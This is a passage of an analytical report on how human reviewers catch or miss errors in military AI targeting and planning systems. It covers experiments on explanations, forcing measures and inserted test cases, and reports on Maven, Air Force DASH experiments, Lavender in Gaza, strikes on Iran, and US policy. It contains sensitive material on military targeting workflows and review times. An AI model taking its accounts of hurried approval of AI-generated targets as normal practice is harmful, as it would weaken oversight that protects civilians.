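The extra information made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and the gap between the two acceptance rates stayed at about 12 percentage points. Their overall accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right. Accepting all of it would have given an accuracy of 75%. The second display is an improvement for someone selling used cars, but a targeting staff that used it would approve 20 more wrong recommendations.

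Two other groups saw either the explanations or the separate assessments. Across all four groups, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that drop could be due to chance. The separate assessments reduced rejection of wrong advice more clearly, from 41.9% to 35.8%. This happened only when the photographs and the technical data led to the same verdict. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether the two agreed or not, so agreement was no reason for more trust. All the assessments came from one model, as they might in a military system that reports that "image and radio data agree", whereas in practice agreement is usually some evidence when the sources are independent.

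*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld (2023), argues that explanations often fail because they improve decisions only as far as they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If a program only states that a path to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the program draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawn path works like the certificates for convoy routes, and it is equally useful whether or not it reflects how the program found the answer. Checking the path can confirm that the exit is reachable, but finding a fault in it does not prove that the maze has no exit.

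Most explanations in research instead show which words or features influenced the program most. A reader can find such an explanation plausible even when the answer is wrong, and a careful reader may reject a correct answer because its explanation is poor. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these 24, people with AI did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

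This match between theory and results may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and there were only five successes. Separate evidence supports the role of effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject more of its wrong answers. Both explanations and links also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

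According to *VArify* (2026), even specialists in knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, trusted wrong outputs too much when helpful-looking diagrams came with them. The thesis of Fok and Weld suggests that a targeting staff could test any planned explanation by asking what an officer could find in it that would show her the recommendation is wrong. A link to the original video frame passes this test for the label "truck", but a list of factors that contributed to the label "combatant" mostly does not.

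### Explainability and false assurance

Both the ICRC and the US Defense Department name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explainability is useful mainly to the engineers who design and repair such systems. An engineer can spend a week on one strange output, but an officer in combat has to decide quickly. An explanation short enough for the officer to read leaves out most of the factors behind the output, and a complete one would take too long and require technical training.

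Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program marks the parts of a photograph that counted most towards a label. In a photograph of a dog, the program marks almost the same areas for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". An officer who sees a truck marked in this way learns that the network used the truck's pixels, but not whether the label is correct.

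Wood mainly worries that explanations give false assurance. If a system explains itself, commanders may believe that anyone with general training can operate it, or that experience with one system is enough for another. They may then cut the long joint practice that, in his view, makes its use safe. He compares this practice to the way soldiers learn to work with animals, where a handler can predict what a dog will do without being able to explain it. Wood's paper is a philosophical argument and contains no experiment. The used-car study supports one part of it, since explanations made people more willing to accept advice, but no result cited here shows that commanders cut training because a system is explainable.

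### Recording one's own judgement first

Another measure is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person studies the case, records an answer and her confidence in it, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. An officer who has already identified a vehicle as a tractor is bound to notice if the system calls it a truck. If she sees the system's answer first, she may look only for features that fit it.

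The procedure can also help people choose which cases to check fully. In an earlier example, an AI system was right in 90% of cases and a person in 70%, with independent errors and two possible answers. Over 1,000 cases they disagree 340 times, and these disagreements include 70 of the system's 100 errors. The other 30 go unnoticed because the person makes the same mistake. If a first judgement takes 20 seconds and a full check 20 minutes, judging every case and fully checking only the disagreements takes 119 hours, compared with 333 hours for fully checking every case. If the person is right only half the time, they disagree with the system in 500 cases, which include 50 of its errors, no more than 500 cases picked at random would include on average.

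Psychologists call this procedure a cognitive forcing measure because it interrupts people before they can simply accept advice. Other such measures delay the advice or ask the user to consider alternatives. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than simple explanations did. It also describes a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from cognitive forcing.

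*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. The difficulty of the task may also matter, because people with little basis for a first judgement have little reason to defend it.

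At West Point, every cadet answered before seeing the advice. The researchers did this to measure whether cadets changed their minds. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether answering first helps. Answering first is also impractical for some outputs. An officer can form her own view of a video frame in seconds, but to do the same for 400 reports she has to read them, and then she no longer needs an AI summary.

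### Displaying confidence and routing doubtful cases

A system can also show how sure it is. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides measures against overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Confidence displays belong to the second group. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's confidence score helped people rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right. According to *Is That Clear?*, people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but".

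A confidence score gives the reviewer no new evidence about the case. She may look again if the score is 60%, but a second look will not help if the image is too blurred to settle the question. The score also does not help her when the system is confident and wrong. Its main use may therefore be to decide which cases should get the 20-minute check.

Suppose the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence contain 60 of the system's 100 errors. Assume also that a reviewer catches 90% of errors with a full check and 30% with a 20-second look.

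| Plan for 1,000 recommendations | Time | Errors caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for every case | 5.6 hours | 30 |
| 20 minutes for the 200 doubtful cases, 20 seconds for the rest | 71 hours | 66 |
| 20 minutes for every case | 333 hours | 90 |

Routing the 200 low-confidence cases to thorough review catches 36 more errors and takes about 65 extra hours. Thoroughly checking the remaining 800 cases as well catches only 24 more and takes another 262 hours. These figures assume that errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases. If those cases contain only 20 errors, routing catches 42 errors in total instead of 66. The total also falls from 66 to 58 if reviewers take the absence of a warning as approval and so catch only 10% of the errors in the other 800 cases.

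Officers can also refer doubtful cases themselves, but only if they admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people suspended judgement less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. In one of its studies, paying people for correct answers made them more willing to suspend judgement, with or without the advice. A staff could therefore ask officers, before showing them the system's label, whether they can identify an object. Nobody should penalise an officer for answering "no", because she would soon learn to answer "yes" even when she was unsure.

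### Training on known failures

A confidence score may be high even where the system fails, but people who know where it tends to fail can check those cases anyway. Fok and Weld mention photographers, who usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. They also describe a user who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms, so she can accept its alarms and spend her time on the cases where it raises none.

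Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors are among the 150 cases involving vehicles under trees. An officer who has learned this can check all 150 thoroughly in 50 hours. The knowledge may go out of date with the next software update, and an enemy who also learns it will look for another weakness. A trained officer may also check vehicles in the open less carefully, even though the other 40 errors are there.

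The best evidence for training comes from airports, where screeners search X-ray images of baggage for weapons. Many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which found that screeners need computer-based training at the start and regular training afterwards to keep their detection rates high. International rules require both. Because this training teaches screeners what weapons look like rather than when a machine's advice is wrong, the findings support repeated practice with realistic cases more than any particular course on AI failures.

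### Inserting known false cases

Reviewers tend to miss errors when errors are very rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they decided sooner that no target was present and looked at fewer objects in each image.

Airports counter this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and afterwards displays a message that the threat was not real. Supervisors learn what share of the inserted threats each screener finds. At many airports, European rules require screeners whose share falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

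*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether inserted cases also help people find the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on hundreds of screens, only 10% of which contained a T. Each student did the task once without help and once with 50 extra screens followed by feedback. With the extra screens, they found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the review model, this is an increase in the share of errors caught with almost no increase in wrong rejections. Becker and colleagues also cite experiments on other measures with disappointing results, in which people still missed rare targets after a forced delay before answering, or after software had shown them which parts of the screen they had not looked at.

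The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both T and O, the insertions improved detection of each letter according to how often it appeared on the inserted screens. Eye tracking suggested that the insertions drew people's attention to similar shapes and did not make them search more thoroughly. Feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common. These results suggest that inserting tractors labelled "truck" may help targeting officers catch other mislabelled tractors, but would probably not help them notice that a correctly labelled truck belongs to a civilian.

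Inserted cases must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from a European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* About 34% showed a visible fault or an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the inserted threats. Nobody knows how many they recognised as artificial, but the effect on their scores could be large. For example, a screener who spots 34% of the insertions by their faults and finds half of the others would score 67%, but would find only half of the real weapons.

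Suppose a military system is wrong in 1% of cases and the staff adds 50 known false recommendations to every 1,000 real ones. The share of wrong cases rises to 5.7%, and reviewing the additions at 20 minutes each takes almost 17 hours. If the officer rejects 30 of the 50, her catch rate for such errors is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 74%. The ten real errors would be too few for an estimate this precise, even if someone later identified all of them. But an inserted target that leaves the review by mistake could lead to a real strike. The software would have to withdraw every inserted target whatever the officer decides, and a simple monitor outside the AI system should block the coordinates of those targets.

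### A second reviewer with separate evidence

In the opening example, one reviewer misses 50 of the 100 errors. If a second reviewer works equally well and their mistakes are independent, only 25 errors get past both. But if one objection is enough to stop a recommendation, the staff rejects 171 correct recommendations instead of 90. The time spent on review also nearly doubles.

Two people who watch the same blurred clip will often make the same mistake. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the formula for pairs of AI checkers implies that the second person catches only a quarter of the errors the first one missed, so 37.5 of those 50 errors still pass. For searches for rare targets, Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second person reduced misses and another in which it did not, and they add that the cost may be prohibitive.

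An independent review therefore depends more on separate evidence than on a separate person. One officer could judge the video while another judges the intercepted calls, and each should record her verdict before seeing the other's or the AI system's. The second officer also must not rely on a report that someone wrote after seeing the system's label.

Colleagues may also influence each other's checking habits. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which users who saw others accept AI output unchecked began to check less themselves, until hardly anyone did. Checking spread when users could see others doing it. The simulated users followed rules written by the researchers, so the result is a hypothesis about how people behave, not a measurement. It suggests a risk in double review, where each reviewer may skip the check because she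 assumes the other will do it.

### How far the results carry over to military staffs

Two of the experiments on military participants tested related measures. The Israeli experiments tested how more detailed information affected approval, rather than whether it helped people catch errors. The West Point cadets did work under time pressure. Describing a source as "extensively tested" worked somewhat like a general confidence display and changed the cadets' reliance without improving it.

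The evidence for the other measures comes from other settings. The experiments on explanations and cognitive forcing used civilian tasks such as pricing cars and making psychiatric judgements. The evidence for training comes from airport screening, and the evidence for inserted targets comes from screening and from students looking for letters. The benefit of routing in the table above is a calculated figure.

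Screening differs from targeting in two ways that favour these measures. A screener who is unsure can have the bag searched by hand, which takes a few minutes and shows what is in it. An officer who doubts the label "combatant" often has no such search available, and may only be able to look longer at the same evidence. Screeners also know what kinds of item to look for, such as guns, knives and explosives, whereas an AI system can make kinds of error that nobody has seen before.

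### Learning together

Stadelmann and colleagues want people and AI systems to train as a unit, an approach they call co-learning. They cite psychological research suggesting that people who only supervise a machine become bored and start to approve its outputs mechanically. In co-learning, people correct the system, the system keeps learning from their corrections, and its explanations help people see when it is reliable. A European research project is developing the idea for operators of critical infrastructure networks.

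Their military example is a rescue team that has seconds to decide whether to pick up a person who may be the missing soldier, or to leave because the person's identity is in doubt or the scene could be an ambush. The team has practised with its AI system in a "co-learning lab", a training ground with cameras and tracking equipment. Engineers have used the recordings to adjust the system to the habits of the team's sergeant, so that it shows her what she tends to overlook. She has learned when its recommendations are reliable. In the review model, her experience should raise the share of errors she catches, and the tailored display should save time.

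Stadelmann and colleagues call part of this proposal speculative and report no trial of it. A system that adapts to each team is also hard to test. If 50 teams each train their own version, testers learn little about the others from testing one, and the results go out of date whenever a system learns more. When the sergeant leaves, her successor also gets an assistant trained for someone else.

One of their ideas could make errors harder to stop. They imagine that a team that too often ignores advice from its "digital comrade" might lose the assistant, and they expect this risk to make soldiers follow its ethical recommendations more readily. But the risk of losing useful equipment also gives soldiers a reason to accept wrong advice. A system meant to support human review should make a justified rejection as easy as possible.

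### Judging the whole team

Every measure so far depends on how people, software and working conditions fit together. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary the US Army War College published in August, Pfaff (2026) concludes that armies should judge this whole arrangement instead of the model alone. He accepts that reliability is a sensible standard for a program that identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check its answers. It works less well for plans and predictions of enemy intent, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

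Pfaff proposes three criteria for such cases. The team should have a clear and accurate picture of the situation, form plausible explanations that guide action, and revise them when events contradict them. Commanders would assess all three in each round of decisions. He reports no trial and gives no measure of "fit", so two commanders could disagree about how well the same staff does.

He also repeats an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. That can happen, but as an earlier calculation showed, a staff can catch a much smaller share of a more reliable system's errors and still act on fewer wrong answers. Judging the whole team therefore requires counting the errors that get through, as well as the share that people catch.

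The choice of standard also affects individual officers. Fok and Weld object that the usual standard of appropriate reliance judges people by luck, because it depends only on whether the advice turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, she acts sensibly when she relies on it in a case she cannot decide, even if this is the one case in 100,000 where it fails. They would ask whether she relied on the source she had reason to expect to be right. This resembles the legal view that the duty to verify a target is one of conduct, not result. An army needs the usual standard to count harm and Fok and Weld's standard to judge the officer.

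Mathematical methods offer little help in verifying teams of people and machines. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, a review of research on aviation, Wang and Pinto (2023) explain that verifying a team by simulation or proof requires models of the machine, its surroundings and the person. The person is the hardest to model because human performance depends on states such as workload, trust and boredom, which researchers struggle to define or measure. Wang and Pinto add that safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as a protection against the machine's failures, although people fail too. Such an analysis would assume that human review works.

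Trials remain the more practical way to judge a team. Evaluators can test a complete staff, with its normal equipment, shift lengths and deadlines, on a long series of cases whose answers are known only to the evaluators. They can count the wrong recommendations the staff accepts, the right ones it rejects and the hours it needs, then repeat the trial with a new display or procedure to see which of these change. Forecasts and plans have no answer known in advance, so evaluators can instead plant a false premise in the data and record whether anybody finds it.

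Designers can look for weak points even earlier. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) list every exchange between the person and the machine and ask how each could fail. In their invented example, an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the recommendations take too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore them or follow them without understanding. One remedy the paper suggests is monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

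In the review model, the reviewer accepts 860 of 1,000 recommendations. If good and bad recommendations arrive in random order, the chance that she accepts any particular 50 in a row is 0.86⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1,900. A supervisor who sees such a run has reason to ask whether the system has improved, the cases were easy, or the reviewer has stopped checking. Inserting a few false cases would help to tell which.

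## Evidence from exercises and wartime use

Armed forces publish little about how their AI decision-support systems perform outside the laboratory, and most of it concerns speed. Officials report how many targets or plans a staff produced in an hour but seldom how many were wrong. Much of the other evidence comes from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

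The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System is that about 20 people using it matched a staff of more than 2,000. The larger staff supported the American cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war, and many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers find possible targets, determine which are lawful, assign them to units and, in the final stages, fire live rounds at practice targets.

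Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. She studied how the army and its suppliers built the software, and deliberately left out details of the system because the army was already using it in operations. The claim that the two staffs performed equally well is therefore about efficiency, and doesn't show that they made equally few mistakes. The general who championed the project also measured its progress by efficiency. The cell in Iraq also faced an enemy who moved and hid, while the exercises ended with practice targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the comparison and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it quotes Probasco, so the two publications count as one source.

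Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a cell of 20 people did this, with one person handling each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per target. If three people had to look at each target in turn, they would have 24 seconds each.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy dropped in surroundings unlike the deserts that made up most of its training data. These figures are old for AI, and current models may do much better. They also don't measure false alarms, which matter most where real targets are rare.

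Even at 60%, Maven could find more targets than the analysts. If analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images and find 84% of the targets in them, they find 8.4% of all the targets, while a program that searches every image at 60% finds 60%. The assumption that most images go unseen is realistic. CSIS cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. The test result supports having people check what Maven finds, but it is a poor reason to stop using Maven for the search.

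Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because developers attended the exercises and released new versions in 90-day cycles. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C". An exercise is one of the few places where someone knows the location and identity of every target in advance, so the army could calculate real error rates from Scarlet Dragon. It has not published any, and may not have calculated them.

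### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more about its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each one, companies spend about two weeks building AI tools for one step of battle planning, and the Air Force compares the results with those of military crews. DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. DASH-3, that September, covered complete courses of action, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship.

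| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for human crews | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time for AI tools | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Usable human plans | No figure, but "on par" with the tools | 48% |
| Usable machine plans | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

In the DASH-2 experiment, crews needed 320 seconds per plan and the software needed 0.8 seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. These times explain why Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI made plans about 400 times faster than people in the experiment.

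Claude warned that not all of the quickly produced plans were workable. For instance, a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would keep the sensor from detecting the target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, is more positive. It reports that the tools were as accurate as the crews, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is a projection that the crews did not see in the experiment.

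Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Checking all 300 for 20 seconds each would take an officer 100 minutes, over six times as long as the crews took to make their own plans. But she doesn't have to check them all. If 70% are valid and she checks them in random order, she finds a valid one after 1.4 attempts on average, provided she can recognise it. A short program could also remove solutions that use infrared weapons on a cloudy day before she saw them, because that mistake breaks a rule that someone can write down.

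The figures of 97% and 48% from DASH-3 are the strongest public evidence that AI can plan better than a military staff. They come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, and from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article by Henley, a public affairs officer. The Air Force designed the scenarios, ran the experiment and judged the plans. Neither account names the judges, defines "viable and tactically valid" or gives the number of plans. We cannot tell whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

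The uncertainty in the 97% success rate depends heavily on how many plans were tested. If the best tool produced 32 valid plans out of 33, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to almost 100%. With 970 valid plans out of 1,000, the interval would be 96% to 98%, but this assumes that the plans are independent, which hundreds of variations on a few problems are not.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Six companies and one in-house team took part, and the published accounts give no figures for the other six tools. Seeing only the best result can lead readers to overrate the tool, as it would have led the buyer in the earlier example to overrate a detector after seeing only the cleanest of 20 test results, though the effect is smaller here. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average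 crew.

Ohlund himself gave more reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving ships, cyber operations and electronic signals. Most crew members had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with invented data instead of the classified networks they knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the best tools retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the winning tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text for its software. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work while the situation changed.

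Weather was a known weakness after DASH-2, but DASH-3 could not test it properly. Henley explains that the simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund's team saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented facts, during the experiment, but a plan can contain only true facts and still fail, as a plan relying on the infrared weapon would.

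The most useful figure here would be the share of bad machine plans that the crews noticed. Henley describes the final comparison in DASH-2 as between people alone and people with machines, yet the published results mostly describe what the software produced. A notice on BidNet Direct inviting companies to the plan-generation experiment lists questions the Air Force wanted to answer, including how many decision opportunities people recognised or missed. The public articles about DASH-3 do not report that number. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests that she was correcting them rather than just approving them.

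Later experiments have added little on this point. In May 2026 the Air Force combined several planning steps in an experiment called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. The official article on the latest DASH, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), reports that the tools freed up operators' attention. It does not give the percentage of plans that were usable, so outsiders cannot check whether the 97% figure holds in new scenarios. Ohlund said after DASH-3 that none of its tools was ready for operational use, and that making such plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

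### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about human review in war concern Israel's use of two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

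In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. They also said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use.

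Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only where the system had led to a woman, for example because she was using a suspect's phone. It could not distinguish a fighter from his brother or from another man with the same name.

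Analysts judged the sample behind the 10% error rate, presumably from intelligence records, so a person whom the records wrongly described as a militant would have counted as a correct answer. One officer told +972 that the number of names changed with the military's threshold for counting someone as a member of Hamas. A lower threshold adds people with weaker connections to the group, so an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at another.

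The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the database in question only helped analysts cross-reference intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own directives. In December 2024 the Washington Post contradicted this, citing sources who said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and lowered this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops attacked without any such intelligence.

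The military described what its rules required, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be true if people under pressure ignored the rules. The sources may also have worked in different units or at different times, and readers cannot question them. But several people with direct knowledge gave similar accounts to two newsrooms, so it is hard to dismiss short reviews as an invention, though it remains unclear how common they were.

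On its website in 2023, the military stated that the goal of the Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match would not show whether the system was accurate, because analysts who approved everything would match a poor system as completely as careful analysts would match a perfect one. Someone has to examine cases in which the system was wrong to tell these two situations apart.

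### The pace of strikes on Iran

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. News reports say that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that the system helped generate and rank targets at a pace unthinkable five years earlier.

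A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent longer on each because many people work at once and armed forces prepare target lists long before a war. If each target had needed a 20-minute check that day, 28 officers split between two 12-hour shifts could have done it. The staff must have had many reviewers, early preparation or short reviews, but the daily total isn't enough to determine which.

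Faster work also does not necessarily mean less analysis. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, a case that took 100 minutes would have included three minutes of analysis. A staff that works ten times as fast has ten minutes per case and can still spend three of them on analysis. CSIS also reports an anonymous official's claim that language models make targeting another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, only two minutes remain for the whole case, less than analysis alone used to take. Cukor's percentages are an impression, not a measurement, but the example shows why speed alone is not enough to tell whether review has become weaker. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it provides no error rates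 to support this.

Summers doubts that Western forces can keep their current kind of oversight at such speeds. He points to British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still turn a local community or an ally against the force. Software can gather the facts for the policy question sooner, but there are no confirmed past answers from which a model could learn to answer it, and people need time to debate it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people must keep making, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. Witnesses at the September congressional hearing that Oliverio covered also said that human approval may not be enough to keep control.

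### The rules on human review

The American rule that people cite most often in this debate, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems like Maven very well. The directive, last revised in January 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or rank targets for an operator, but as parts of a weapon. Separate software that gives a headquarters a list of targets is not a weapon, even if the military strikes every target on the list. Such software comes under the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI, its ordinary targeting procedures and the law of armed conflict.

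The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify what the training should contain or how to find out whether it works. A state might satisfy the text with a two-hour lecture on automation bias, and the studies of training in the previous section offer few methods it could copy instead.

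Pentagon policy has since shifted to favor faster adoption. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. That leaves testers a month per model to run the roughly 3,000 error-free trials needed to support a claimed error rate of 0.1%.

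The strategy also calls for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused because its terms ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Whatever officers learned in Iran about when to distrust Maven's summaries may not help much once a different model writes them.

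A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years, and its current mandate leads up to a review conference in November 2026. Neither its talks nor the American directive covers a targeting list that an officer approves. The General Assembly has arranged separate informal exchanges in 2026 on AI in the military domain as a whole. Decision support falls within their scope, but they are not negotiations on binding rules.

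### Why outsiders cannot compute an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the total number of cases, and at least one of these is missing for wartime systems. The rates that would be useful also require different data.

| Rate | What a person would need to compute it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of struck targets that were wrong | All strikes and the truth about each target | A total for the first day in Iran, and findings on some strikes |
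| Share of AI recommendations that were wrong | All recommendations, including rejected ones, and the truth about each | An anonymous report of an internal check of Lavender |
| Share of wrong recommendations that people rejected | The wrong recommendations and what reviewers did with them | No figures |
| Share of real targets that the system missed | An independent search of the same area | An old test of Maven |

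Journalists and aid groups can sometimes show that a strike hit the wrong place. Suppose they confirm five such cases among 1,000 targets. The error rate is at least 0.5%, but it is 5% if they confirm only one wrong strike in ten. They are most likely to find strikes that killed many people in places they can reach. A strike on a wrongly identified truck on an empty road may go unnoticed.

A wrong strike also does not prove that an AI output was wrong. The weapon may have missed, an officer may have overruled a correct warning, or the error may have been in a database that predates the software. After the bombing of a school in Minab, for example, public debate turned immediately to AI targeting. To establish the cause of a wrong strike, investigators need military records of the recommendation as the officer saw it, the sources it was based on and what the officer checked, and the military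 may not have kept them.

Secrecy explains only part of the problem. The armed forces know how many recommendations they accepted and rejected, but they often don't know which were right, because nobody has visited the site. Someone has to go there, or at least collect reports from people who were there. In the US military, this was the job of civilian harm staff.

### The staff who look for mistakes

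In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 measures grouped under 11 objectives. Its inspector general reviewed the results in a May 2026 report (DoD OIG, 2026). By February 2025 the department had set up a centre for civilian protection, hired specialists and completed three of five planned pre-production releases of a shared incident database. The inspectors rated most objectives as mostly complete and the rest as partly complete. Senior officials then proposed to abolish or shrink much of the programme. By the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish, the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

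Slow hiring and weak leadership had already delayed the work. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for which measure until December 2024, in the last year of the plan, and has not met since. But the inspectors found that the February 2025 proposals stopped progress and reversed some of it, although Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026. Many specialists left or moved to other jobs.

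The database was the most important loss for measuring how often targeting goes wrong. It would have recorded incidents and the lessons drawn from them in one format across all commands. The Army stopped paying for it before its planned start on 1 October 2025. The database alone would not have produced error rates for AI, because each record would also have to show which AI output the staff had relied on. But without common records of harm, there is nothing to link that information to. The older records also had gaps. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, could not draw proper lessons from civilian casualties because the paperwork on them was incomplete.

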